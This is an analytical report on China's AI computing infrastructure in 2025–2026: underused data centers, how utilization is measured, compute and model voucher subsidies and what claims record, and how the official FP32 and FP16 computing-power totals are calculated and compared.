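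The rate covers all computing facilities, including ordinary data centers that store files and run websites, so AI centers could be much emptier. 科技四少 writes that many AI centers use only 20% to 30% of their cabinets.

央视新闻 reports that China had 15.56 million standard racks in service in June 2026, so a rack occupancy rate of 71.4% would leave about 4.4 million empty. The national total of computing power counts servers, so it excludes empty racks but includes installed servers that nobody uses. The occupancy rate doesn't measure how many servers are unused.

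Occupancy has nevertheless improved. The industry average was below 60% in 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and operators have added many racks since. CAICT counted 10.85 million in June 2025, about 30% fewer than there were a year later. To raise the occupancy rate while adding so many racks, operators must have installed a lot of equipment. 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026), which covers the ministry's next quarterly announcement, gives a new total for computing power but no new occupancy rate.

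### How hard the chips work

An article on the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), distinguishes five meanings of "utilization": the share of racks that are filled, the share of installed machines that stay switched on, the load on the chips while they run, the useful training work left after delays and breakdowns, and the share of capacity that earns money. A center could fill 90% of its racks while its chips did 18% of the work they could do in theory, if it rented them out for 40% of the available hours and they ran at 45% of their rated speed during those hours.

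According to CAICT, Chinese AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%. The technology outlet TMTPost similarly estimated that customers used 560 million of 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024, or about a third. If the two figures are comparable, the share used rose only slightly.

The count behind the 36.8% must leave out most of China's accelerators. Its 3.8 billion card-hours are what about 430,000 accelerators would supply in a year, and customers in China bought more than 2.7 million in 2024 alone, according to the IDC figures that CAICT cites. The count probably covers centers that rent out capacity and excludes much of the capacity that large technology companies use themselves. 郭 nevertheless treats the 36.8% as a national rate and concludes that more than 60% of China's intelligent computing power is idle.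 赛格大道 goes further, writing that more than half of the 500 centers are empty, but a low average rate of use doesn't show how many centers have no customers.

Other estimates put average use at AI centers close to 30%. One comes from the research institute of Inspur, a large server maker. Another comes from Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, who explained his figure at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. He multiplied 0.6, for how fast the chips run, by 0.5, for how fully customers load them, to get 0.3. Tencent Cloud competes with local centers for customers, so he had some interest in a low figure.

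科技四少 infers from these estimates that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is wasted. That overstates the problem, because no large cluster reaches its full rated speed. In training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, and CAICT considers 40% to 50% of rated speed a good result. A cluster that trained a model day and night could therefore score only 45% on this measure. Zhang's speed factor of 0.6 is above CAICT's range, so the two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing. But his other factor implies that chips are about half loaded on average.

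### Where the idle capacity is

Science and Technology Daily described one underused center that belongs to a western city and stands more than 20 kilometers outside town. Fewer than half of its racks held equipment, and the installed servers were less than 30% used. If the empty racks were meant to hold similar servers, customers were using less than 15% of the planned capacity.

Such a center loses money quickly. Guancha reports that the center was built for about 1,000 chips and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate. With all 1,000 chips installed, that would come to about 3.4 yuan per card-hour if they were always busy and more than 11 yuan at 30% use. 科技四少 puts the break-even point for small western operators at about 70% use.

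CAICT acknowledged in November 2025 that the problem was widespread. Its study found that loads varied greatly between AI computing facilities and that those led by local governments or state platforms, in particular, had yet to deliver their full value. It also said the industry was correcting a tendency to emphasize construction over operation. CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes these centers, so it has little reason to exaggerate their failings.

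The estimate best known abroad, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused, is much less reliable. MIT Technology Review reported it in March 2025. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) explains that the figure came from Chinese news outlets, while the reporter, Caiwei Chen, had her own sources among contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company. Their accounts are better evidence that the market was falling than of any percentage. TechSpot reports that one of them told her everyone seemed to be selling chips and few people were buying.

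A 2026 JPMorgan report gave a similar figure, estimating that up to 80% of China's data centers might be idle. Guancha objects that this combines AI centers with ordinary data centers and supercomputers. The estimate also conflicts with MIIT's occupancy rate, unless many of the occupied racks hold unused machines. Guancha also cites Reuters for a narrower estimate of 20% to 30% use at some data centers. It attributes the low use to hasty local construction, distance from customers and the difficulty of combining different chips and software.

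郭 breaks the problem down by size and owner. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips generally fill over 70% of their racks, and their server use is between 25% and 40%. The leading centers with around 1,000 chips reach 60% to 85%, while most that are state-owned or in western China reach 25% to 45% and lose money year after year. Centers with fewer than 500 chips compete mainly on price, and most also lose money. 郭 doesn't give a source for each range, and it's unclear whether "use" means the same thing for every size.

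Local officials had an incentive to build centers even if nobody rented them. According to 赛格大道, their superiors assess them on investment, number of racks and PFLOPS of computing capacity, all of which rise when a center opens. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan.

### Has demand in 2026 filled the centers?

In 2023 many Chinese companies rushed to train their own large models, and investors built computing centers to serve them. Most of those companies had given up by 2024, before ordinary use of AI had grown enough to replace their demand. Caijing's sources expected this gap in demand to close by about mid-2025. Demand for AI computing has grown enormously since the glut began.

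Ordinary use did grow. Chinese AI models processed about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to NDA figures in CAICT's 2026 report on computing services. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2026 that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle. Guancha reports that the best clusters of the other large cloud companies and the carriers are also in short supply. Some leading operators have orders booked until 2028, according to 科技四少.

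Much of this demand has bypassed the idle centers. CAICT writes that training a large general-purpose model requires a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips, while centers with a few hundred PFLOPS are suited to adapting smaller models or answering users' requests. A small center therefore can't handle the largest training jobs, and it competes for the rest with cloud companies, whose services are better known and whose data centers are usually closer to customers.

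The west has more capacity than local demand can fill. At the end of June 2026, it had 32.6% of China's intelligent computing power and the east had 55.9%, according to government figures that 郭 cites. A market estimate puts the west's share of demand at 11%, so about two-thirds of its capacity would need customers from elsewhere. The regional capacity figures are also more direct evidence of a partial westward shift than the hubs' share of the total.

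Some western cities have found customers. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing. It has attracted companies including DeepSeek, Huawei and Alibaba, and the capacity of its operating and planned data centers has reached about 12.5 gigawatts, according to 赛格大道. Qingyang, in Gansu, had 306 EFLOPS by October 2026, according to 央视新闻. Its goal for the whole year was over 150. None of these figures measures how busy the chips are, but large companies are unlikely to keep expanding at sites they can't use. A western location is evidently less of a handicap for a company that brings its own workload than for a city that builds first and then looks for customers.

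郭 argues that China as a whole is short of advanced computing, comparing 2,185 EFLOPS of capacity in June with expected demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026. But the demand figure matches IDC's forecast of China's *capacity* for 2026, reported by 赵 (2026) in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*. The official total had already passed that forecast by the end of September. Better evidence of a shortage is that cloud companies have little spare computing capacity and that Chinese firms are investing heavily in data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

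Officials have responded by tightening approvals. In late September 2026, 证券时报 reported that new projects now need customers' orders before approval and a professional outside company to run them. It also reported that large amounts of low-end computing were still idle while operators of advanced centers could not meet demand. The new rules may prevent more idle centers, but they won't create customers for chips that cities have already bought, and those chips become less attractive each time a faster one comes out.

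## How do compute vouchers work, and what do they record?

Compute vouchers (算力券) usually cover 10% to 50% of a bill for rented AI computing. To collect the money, the customer or its provider must give officials a contract, invoices and evidence of use. Some claims therefore contain details missing from the national statistics, such as which chips a company used and when. Governments publish little of this information, and companies that don't claim a subsidy don't have to file it.

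Some cities issue a voucher that the customer hands to the provider in place of cash. Others reimburse customers who have already paid the full bill.

### Shenzhen's rules

Shenzhen uses the first method. *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), from the municipal science and technology bureau (深圳市科技创新局), opens the vouchers to companies, universities and research institutes in the city that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting AI computing. The computing must be used for training, including fine-tuning, or for inference that tests the results of training, so a company can't use a voucher to run a finished chatbot for its customers.

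The applicant first signs a contract with an approved provider, then uploads it with a description of the work, audited accounts, a tax certificate and its consent to an audit of the computing. It must also prove that the project leader and two main team members work full-time in Shenzhen. The bureau allows 60 working days for its review, which includes posting the proposed awards for public comment. A voucher covers up to 50% of the contract, or 60% for a company less than a year old, and each applicant can receive up to 10 million yuan a year.

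In Shenzhen, providers need separate approval under 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025). Each must have a telecom license, at least 300 PFLOPS of AI computing at FP16, and a platform that logs customers' use. About 300 H100s provide that much computing, so a fairly small center can qualify.

Shenzhen pays the computing provider only after the work is done. For example, an established company that signs a contract worth 4 million yuan can receive a voucher for up to 2 million and pays the rest itself. After delivering the computing, the provider applies for the voucher amount under the city's 2026 redemption rules, submitting invoices, proof of the customer's bank transfer, service records and evidence of what the training produced. If the final bill is lower than the contract price, the subsidy falls. The voucher expires with the contract, and the provider and customer cannot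 have ownership ties.

### Paying first and claiming later

In Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the southeast of the capital, customers pay for computing power first and claim the subsidy afterwards. Under the zone's rules for the first half of 2026, the subsidy covers up to 30% of the cost of renting accelerators, excluding storage and networking. Experts review each claim, an outside firm audits the accounts, and the zone names the successful applicants before it pays them. Applications for January to June opened on 31 August, so a company that paid a bill in January had to wait at least seven months to apply.

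Shanghai's 2026 notice on voucher claims sets four application rounds for the year. A company can file its own claim or let its provider file through the city's computing platform. Hunan province accepts customers that spend as little as 50,000 yuan a year but reviews claims only once a year, according to 湖南省政府门户网站's *每年最高能领1000万元！湖南算力券这样领* (2026).

### From 17 cities to bigger subsidies

The NDRC endorsed vouchers in its guidance for East Data West Computing after a meeting in December 2023, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. At least 17 cities had promised them by 2024. OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing ‘vouchers’ to its underpowered start-ups*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, puts their typical value at $140,000 to $280,000, or about 1 to 2 million yuan. Start-ups were struggling to rent chips because large cloud companies had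 canceled contracts and kept scarce Nvidia hardware for themselves and their most important customers.

Zhejiang's offer of up to 8 million yuan was generous by those standards, but several programs now pay more. The table compares the main ones. Shanghai's terms come from the Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Beijing's city-level terms come from its 2026 rules, and Jiangxi's provincial terms come from its voucher regulations.

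| Program | Yearly budget (million yuan) | Maximum share of the bill | Yearly cap per user (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 | 30% | no figure |
| Beijing E-Town | 100 | 30% | 20 |
| Hunan | 100 | 30% | 10 |
| Hohhot | 50 | no figure | no figure |
| Shenzhen | no figure | 50% (60% for new companies) | 10 |
| Beijing (city) | no figure | 10% to 50%, by type of project | 0.3 to 30 |
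| Zhejiang | no figure | no figure | 8 |
| Jiangxi | no figure | 20% | 1 |

Voucher caps have risen quickly. 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) set Shenzhen's cap at 3 million yuan for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. Beijing's cap was 2 million under its 2024 rules, while its 2026 rules offer up to 30 million to certain research institutes. Beijing's 2025 rules were for large users. Projects needed at least 20 million yuan of computing in one category and at least 80 million in each of the other two.

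The budgets are still small compared with the cost of building data centers. Wuhan has announced 100 million yuan of vouchers and Guiyang 140 million, according to 虎嗅网's *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026). Together with the four budgets in the table, these total about 1.1 billion yuan, a little over 1% of what China Mobile and China Telecom planned to invest in computing in 2024.

### What Shanghai's 600 million yuan can buy

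If Shanghai spent its whole voucher budget and paid 30% of every bill, it would support 2 billion yuan of rentals. Rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract. This example assumes 10 yuan per card-hour, close to the running cost of the underused western center that Guancha described. At that price, 2 billion yuan buys 200 million card-hours, about a seventh of the 1.4 billion that customers used in Chinese AI centers in 2025, by CAICT's count.

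The 100-day training run in the earlier example, about 9 × 10^25 operations, would take about 62 million card-hours on H100s. The rentals that Shanghai subsidizes could equal three such runs if every chip were as fast as an H100. With Nvidia's older A800, which has less than a third of the H100's rated speed, they would equal about one.

No single user could get that much support. At 10 yuan per card-hour, the run would cost about 620 million yuan. Shenzhen's maximum subsidy would cover less than 2% of that, and Beijing's about 5%. Shenzhen pays a full 50% only on contracts of up to 20 million yuan. A contract of that size would buy 2 million card-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^24 operations on H100s, or one-thirtieth of the run. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also concludes that vouchers suit smaller, specialized models rather than the largest general ones. A leading developer could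 still claim up to the cap, but its claim might cover only a small part of its computing.

### Vouchers for model calls

Many companies that use AI pay by the token to use a model that another company runs, instead of renting chips. Model vouchers (模型券), which some governments call token vouchers, subsidize these bills. Some cities have issued them since 2024. Shanghai's budget for them is 300 million yuan, half its budget for compute vouchers, and the city pays up to 50% of a contract, with a limit of 5 million yuan.

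More governments turned to model vouchers in 2026. In July Beijing E-Town (2026) opened a platform that deducts the subsidy, up to 65%, as soon as a company calls a model. Users no longer have to pay in advance, negotiate separate contracts or wait for reimbursement. In September Hubei province announced that it would subsidize a larger share of computing bills and extend its compute vouchers to models and tokens.

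Some of the offers are tiny. 虎嗅网 describes an entrepreneur in Wuhan who bought a coffee and received 200,000 free tokens, worth $0.50 to $1.50. But the article makes a reasonable case for the change, arguing that tokens are the main cost for most AI companies, while many cities still hand out vouchers for computing those companies can't use.

Model vouchers provide less information about hardware. Shanghai's audit form for them requires the model's name, the provider and the number of tokens, but not the type or number of chips. A company that calls someone else's model may not know what chips the model runs on.

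### Do vouchers help small firms or fill idle centers?

Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* explains that officials want vouchers to lower costs for small companies and bring customers to underused data centers. There is little evidence that they achieve the first aim. 现代快报 (2024), a Jiangsu newspaper, interviewed a technical director in Wuxi who expected vouchers to save his company about 2 million yuan a year. That was a forecast by someone about to receive the money, and his company belongs to a large clothing group.

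Minimum size requirements exclude many of the firms that most need help. In Wuhan's Jiang'an district, an applicant needs annual revenue of 5 million yuan or a team of 20, which 虎嗅网 says rules out the great majority of teams with fewer than ten people. Other programs are more open. Wuhan's citywide vouchers will be available to individual founders in designated start-up communities, according to 钛媒体's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券”*. In September 2026 Beijing introduced "compute innovation vouchers" for small technology firms, which cover up to 25% of a contract, with a limit of 200,000 yuan a year, or 500,000 for firms in recognized incubators. Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs* (2026) reports that MIIT began a campaign in April to make computing affordable for small and medium-sized companies by 2028. This suggests the ministry thinks local vouchers haven't been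 enough.

Vouchers can bring customers to local centers, but they may do little for idle centers elsewhere. Many programs tie the subsidy to local platforms, so a Shanghai company with such a voucher has less reason to send its work to Gansu, even though East Data West Computing is meant to move computing work from east to west. 虎嗅网 also notes that the cost of adapting software to a local platform can cancel out the discount.

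A subsidy also cannot create more chips, as Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, objected in 2024. His objection still applies to the advanced clusters that are fully booked. A subsidy there may help one customer outbid another, or let the provider raise its price, without increasing the amount of computing available.

The design also creates an opportunity for fraud, because a customer and provider could report more use than took place and share the subsidy. Shenzhen, Shanghai, Beijing and Jiangxi all exclude related companies, and Jiangxi can recover money from applicants who submit false documents. There is little public evidence of fraud. 深圳市审计局's *深圳市2025年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2026), the city auditor's annual report, doesn't mention vouchers among its findings. Auditors did refer 42 suspected violations involving 178 million yuan to other authorities. The report doesn't describe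 these cases, so it doesn't rule out voucher fraud.

It's also unclear how much money goes unused, because government announcements give the budget, which is an upper limit, and not the amount eventually paid. Claims could also exceed the budget, in which case Jiangxi will reduce everyone's share.

### What a claim records

The basic claim file is similar across cities. It identifies the applicant and the computing provider, and includes their contract, invoices, proof of payment and a statement of the computing used. Beijing also asks for evidence that the applicant has registered its model with the authorities.

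Shanghai's claim form requires much more detail. For each job, the applicant lists the type and number of chips, the task, the model's number of parameters, the amount of training data in tokens, and the start and end times to the second. The applicant must also bring the original computer logs to the review, where officials can pick any entry and ask to see the matching record. The form's worked example is 128 A800 chips rented for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days. Jobs used 10,190 of those card-days, or 88%. This percentage measures how much of the rented time the chips were occupied, not how fast they ran.

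Officials could use these entries to test whether a claim is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. One job in the example trains a model labeled "8*7B" on 5 billion tokens, using 72 A800s for 51 days. Even if all 56 billion parameters took part in every step, the job would need about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. Those chips could do that in about two days at 40% of their rated speed. The entry is only an illustration, but a gap that large in a real claim would need an explanation, such as repeated passes over the data.

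Computing platforms also create records automatically. Hunan's platform logs purchases made through it, and customers who rent elsewhere must file a form after signing the contract. China Telecom's cloud service, 天翼云, links every voucher deduction on its platform to a numbered billing record. For open-source projects in Beijing, cloud companies such as Alibaba and Baidu give the city details of each project's computing use, and the developer doesn't have to apply. A 2026 notice from Shanghai's data bureau also requires providers that join the city's platform to report the type and scale of their computing resources.

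Very little of this information becomes public. Shenzhen, Beijing E-Town and Jiangxi post proposed or approved awards so that people can object, but their rules don't require them to publish the contracts, invoices or usage logs. An outsider may learn that a company received a subsidy but not what it trained or which chips it used.

The files also miss most large users. A company that trains on its own chips has no rental bill to submit, and the ban on related parties generally excludes a company that rents from its own cloud subsidiary. Beijing won't accept contracts that contain classified information, and it doesn't subsidize hardware that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. Applying is voluntary everywhere, so a developer that wanted to hide a training run could pay the full price.

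## How is the official computing-power total calculated?

MIIT gets its total by adding up the rated speeds of the computers in China's data centers. It publishes the result and a general definition, but not the number of chips or the speed it assigns to each model. CAICT, the ministry's research institute, explains in more detail how to calculate such a total, but applies the method to a different one, based on server sales. For 2021 to 2023, the sales-based total was 44% to 89% higher than the ministry's. The ministry's figure for intelligent computing power rose about eightfold in early 2025, almost certainly because officials began to measure AI chips at a lower precision.

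### From one server to a national total

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) introduced the sales-based method. For ordinary servers, CAICT multiplies the number shipped in China each year by the average speed of a server shipped that year, then adds up the latest six years:

Computing power = sum over six years of (servers shipped in the year × average speed of that year's servers)

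CAICT uses six years because that is roughly a server's service life under asset standards. It calculates the speed from the processors' design. The formula in CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) multiplies the number of processors by the number of cores in each, the clock frequency, and the FP32 operations a core can do per clock cycle.

For example, a server might have two 32-core processors that run at 2.6 billion cycles per second and do 32 operations per core in each cycle. Its rated speed would be 2 × 32 × 2.6 × 10^9 × 32, or about 5.3 × 10^12 operations per second, which is 5.3 TFLOPS (0.0053 PFLOPS). This is fairly typical, since CAICT's totals imply an average of 6.4 TFLOPS for the 21.9 million ordinary servers shipped from 2018 to 2023.

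For AI hardware, CAICT multiplied the number of accelerator chips by their average speed in 2021. Since 2022 it has used the number of AI servers, the machines that hold the chips, instead of the number of chips. An AI server may contain eight accelerators or only one or two, and CAICT doesn't publish the average. For supercomputers, it adds up the computing power of the machines on the international Top500 list and a Chinese list of 100, with some data from manufacturers.

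All of these are theoretical speeds, so idle servers count in full.

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* added a separate measure, infrastructure computing power, which is the computing power of all data centers plus that of all intelligent computing centers. The white paper doesn't explain how to calculate the figure for a single center. Beijing's official glossary instead breaks the total down by chip type, adding the "general" computing power of CPUs to the "high-performance" computing power of GPUs and similar chips. Its formula for computing power per watt specifies FP32.

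The government's national total uses the data-center measure. *数字中国发展报告（2023年）* (2024), an official report on digital development, puts China's total computing power for 2023 at 230 EFLOPS. CAICT gives the same number for data centers that year and attributes it to MIIT.

### Two totals for the same year

CAICT has printed both totals side by side in its annual papers. The figures for 2021 come from the 2022 paper, those for 2022 from *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023), and those for 2023 from the 2025 paper.

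| Year | Data centers (EFLOPS) | Devices shipped over six years (EFLOPS) | Excess of devices over data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 140 | 202 | 44% |
| 2022 | 180 | 302 | 68% |
| 2023 | 230 | 435 | 89% |

The press can call either number "China's computing power," so readers can easily compare the wrong pair. In August 2023 MIIT put the country's total at 197 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). A reader who compared that with the device total for 2022 would conclude that China had lost a third of its computing power in a few months.

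CAICT reports that China's data-center total ranks second in the world, but it estimates other countries' computing power using shipments. That method gave the United States 41% of the world's computing power in 2023 and China 31%.

Some difference between the two totals is to be expected. Companies, universities and factories keep some servers in their own buildings, and these count as shipments but may not appear in data-center statistics. The device total also excludes every machine after six years, even if it is still in use. Chinese data centers had more than 25 million servers in use at the end of 2023, about 2 million more than all the ordinary and AI servers shipped in the previous six years, so some operators evidently keep machines longer than CAICT assumes.

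The excess in the device total is in AI hardware. At the end of 2023, CAICT's device total, which is based on shipments, included 289 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power and about 146 EFLOPS of the other two kinds. A year later, the official data-center total was 280 EFLOPS, of which only 90 EFLOPS was intelligent computing power, according to MIIT figures in China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). That is less than a third of CAICT's figure for the previous year. The official total for the other two kinds, 190 EFLOPS, was higher than CAICT's.

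The two figures may be based on different ratings for the same chips. If both used the same conversion to FP32, the official count would have missed more than two-thirds of the AI servers sold in China, which would matter a great deal to inspectors using the official total to check a declaration.

### Who supplies the figures

The two totals also rely on different sources. CAICT bases the device total on shipment data from commercial research firms, including IDC, Gartner and TrendForce, so that total doesn't depend on what data-center operators tell the government. CAICT takes the data-center total from MIIT.

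| Part of the calculation | Devices shipped | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of quantities | Research firms, supercomputer lists and manufacturers | MIIT |
| Speed of each machine | Yearly averages, unpublished | Unpublished |
| Precision | FP32, with AI chips converted by an unpublished factor | FP32 for 2023 and 2024, now FP16 for AI chips |
| Removal of old machines | After six years | Rule unpublished |
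| Location of a machine | By regional market | Unpublished for individual machines |

How MIIT collects its data is less clear. MIIT's 2023 action plan calls for closer monitoring of rack occupancy and storage capacity, but doesn't describe any form that operators must fill in. The ministry's monitoring platform could supply part of the total, but it showed live information on only 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025. Officials would presumably need other reports or estimates to cover any remaining facilities.

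The ministry's share of the work is also uncertain. *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), from the NDA, credits the 280 EFLOPS total jointly to the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA. It doesn't explain whether the three agencies collected data separately or agreed on one agency's number.

The list of facilities, the number of chips of each model and the speed assigned to each model are unpublished, and inspectors would need these most. They would also want to know how officials treat a facility that reports nothing. If officials leave it out, the total is too low, and if they estimate its capacity, the total includes computers that nobody has reported.

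CAICT itself may have had difficulty getting consistent data. It ranks provinces by a computing-power index, and it dropped data-center capacity and one other indicator from the 2025 edition, citing the availability of data and how representative the indicators were.

### What the totals leave out

CAICT excludes personal computers, phones and edge devices (small computers close to the user). The exclusion matters little for AI training because linking thousands of phones or laptops would be a very poor way to train a large model.

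The geographical exclusions matter more. CAICT's estimates omit Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan because of gaps in the data. Hong Kong belongs to one of the eight hub regions, and an agreement with China would presumably cover it, so inspectors would need a separate count for the city. A count of data centers in China also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent or own in Malaysia and other countries.

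The sales-based method probably misses smuggled chips, unless the research firms have found a way to estimate them. It should include chips that a company has bought and put in storage, at least if they were delivered inside servers. A count of working data centers would miss those stored chips.

According to CAICT, the count of 60 intelligent computing centers for 2023 includes only those with at least 500 AI cards. That count leaves out smaller clusters, but they may still be part of the national total as ordinary data-center equipment.

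The device total is also a poor guide to where computers are. CAICT divides it among provinces by their share of the equipment market, which put 91% of China's computing power in the east in 2023. CAICT attributes Beijing's first place to purchases by the many internet and financial companies based there. A server that a Beijing company buys for a site in Inner Mongolia could therefore count toward Beijing's total. The government's regional figures for June 2026 are a better guide to where the machines are.

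### Why there is no single conversion between FP32 and FP16

The speedup from lower precision varies greatly between chips. An AI accelerator has general-purpose arithmetic units and special units for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. The matrix units are much faster, but they usually work with lower-precision numbers. Nvidia's chips also have an intermediate format, TF32, which lets the matrix units handle FP32 data by dropping some of the digits.

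The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for three chips. Nvidia made the A800 and the H20 for China under American export controls, and the A800 has the same rated speeds as the better-known A100.

| Chip | Ordinary FP32 (TFLOPS) | TF32 (TFLOPS) | FP16 (TFLOPS) | FP16 ÷ ordinary FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 19.5 | 156 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 67 | 495 | 989 | 15 |
| H20 | 44 | 74 | 148 | 3.4 |

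Measuring in FP16 instead of ordinary FP32 would multiply the rating of a cluster of A800s by 16, but that of a cluster of H20s by only 3.4. The H20 is more than twice as fast as the A800 in ordinary FP32 but less than half as fast in FP16, so the change would also reverse which chip is rated higher. To convert a national total from one measure to the other, an outsider would need to know how many chips of each model it included.

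Using TF32 instead of ordinary FP32 would make the ratio 2 for all three chips. Officials could therefore have used one factor for them, but older accelerators such as Nvidia's V100 don't have a TF32 mode, and other manufacturers' chips have their own ratios.

CAICT's figures suggest that it used a faster measure than ordinary FP32 (single precision) for the device total. Its 289 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power came from 1.14 million AI servers, an average of about 254 TFLOPS each. A server with eight A800s reaches only 156 TFLOPS in ordinary FP32, and many of the servers sold between 2018 and 2023 had older or fewer chips. The 2021 average, about 208 TFLOPS, was already too high for ordinary FP32. In its 2021 white paper, CAICT also quoted a "single-precision tensor" speed of 160 TFLOPS for a chip from the Chinese company Enflame, which measures the chip's matrix units.

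If MIIT used ordinary FP32 speeds for data centers while CAICT used matrix speeds for shipments, the same chips would be rated much higher in the device total. This could explain much of the gap in AI hardware even if no servers went unreported. Neither has published its conversion, so incomplete reporting is also possible.

### From 90 to 748 EFLOPS in three months

China's official total for intelligent computing power rose from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 748 EFLOPS at the end of March 2025. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) reports the newer figure, citing MIIT data. Chinese companies couldn't have installed seven times their existing stock of AI chips in one quarter.

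The NDA labels the 2024 total of 280 EFLOPS, which includes the 90 EFLOPS, as FP32. The newspaper doesn't label the March figure of 748 EFLOPS, but later figures in the same series are labeled. A Xinhua report on the first half of 2026 gives 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16 for the end of June, up 177% from a year earlier. That growth implies about 789 EFLOPS for June 2025 (2,185 ÷ 2.77), which matches the 788 EFLOPS that a vice minister of MIIT announced. The June 2025 figure must therefore be in FP16, and the March figure, only 5% lower, probably is too.

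A change of precision can account for an increase of this size. The reported total grew by a factor of 8.3, between the ratios for the H20 and the A800. A stock with equal numbers of the two chips would have a ratio of 7.2. This is only an illustration, since China also has many Huawei chips and older Nvidia models, but it shows that explaining the jump requires no unusual assumptions. *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号* (2025) reports IDC's estimate for 2024 as 725.3 EFLOPS, which also fits a change in measurement better than a sudden rush of new hardware.

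Officials may have widened the count at the same time, for example by adding more private clusters. The published figures can't rule this out, because the end-2024 total isn't available at FP16 and the March 2025 total isn't available at FP32.

The change affects the comparison with China's target for 2025, which was about 105 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power in FP32. Dividing the reported 1,590 EFLOPS by 8.3 gives about 190 EFLOPS, so China probably exceeded the target, but by less than a factor of two. Comparing the raw numbers would give a factor of fifteen. The estimate assumes that the mix of chips didn't change much during 2025.

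FP16 ratings are also ambiguous because Nvidia lists two speeds for the A100 and H100. The higher is double the lower and applies only when a model's numbers contain zeros in a certain pattern. An H100 could therefore count as either 0.99 or 1.98 PFLOPS. If the ministry accepted the higher ratings, its total would represent about half as many chips.

### Percentages that mix the old and new figures

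People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported that the 748 EFLOPS made up 35% of China's total computing power. If so, the total would have been about 2,140 EFLOPS, including about 1,390 EFLOPS from ordinary servers and supercomputers. Three months earlier, ordinary servers and supercomputers had supplied 190 EFLOPS. At the ministry's rate of 500,000 server processors per EFLOPS, the extra 1,200 EFLOPS would have required 600 million more processors. China's data centers had about 25 million servers in 2023.

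The reporter most likely combined the new FP16 figure with an FP32 percentage. The 2023 action plan set a 2025 target of 35% for intelligent computing's share of total computing power, and the share was already 32% at the end of 2024. The 35% could be the target itself or the actual share for March 2025, calculated before the change of precision.

The Henan Provincial Government page *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) contains a similar mistake. It describes the June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS as a "significant increase" from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The page's 32% share is 90 divided by the old total of 280.

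The new precision also makes percentages less meaningful. If officials rate AI chips at FP16 and ordinary servers at FP32, the share of intelligent computing power rises even if no one installs a new chip. With 748 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power and 190 EFLOPS of other computing power, the intelligent share is 80%, compared with 32% three months earlier.

The basis for forecasts is also unclear. In November 2026 Liu Wenqiang, vice president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, predicted that intelligent computing power would exceed 90% of China's total by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). If other computing power were still 190 EFLOPS, the share would already have been 93% in September 2026. Either Liu expects other computing power to grow quickly or he is calculating the total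 differently.

### The series at FP16

The table gives MIIT's figures since the change. The June 2025 figure comes from the vice minister's speech, as reported by Huanqiu's technology site (2025). The December figure is in the ministry's 2026-2030 plan, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the March 2026 figure. The September 2025 value is calculated from the 146% annual growth that the ministry reported a year later.

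| End of | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Increase over the quarter (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | not comparable |
| June 2025 | 788 | 40 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | about 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | about 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |

The latest figure was still 2,592 EFLOPS when Xinhua reported Liu's forecast on November 20. The total rose only 5% in the second quarter of 2025 but 51% in the fourth. The quarterly announcements don't give the number of new chips, so the increases could include capacity at existing facilities that had just begun to report.

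The NDA's figures are mostly compatible with MIIT's. Its total of 780 EFLOPS from August 2025 could be MIIT's 788 rounded down. 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (2026), an anonymous repost of an NDA announcement, gives a less certain figure of 2,450 EFLOPS at FP16 as of July 2026. That is about 6% higher than the roughly 2,320 EFLOPS that steady growth between MIIT's June and September figures would give for the end of July. Different dates or coverage could explain the gap.

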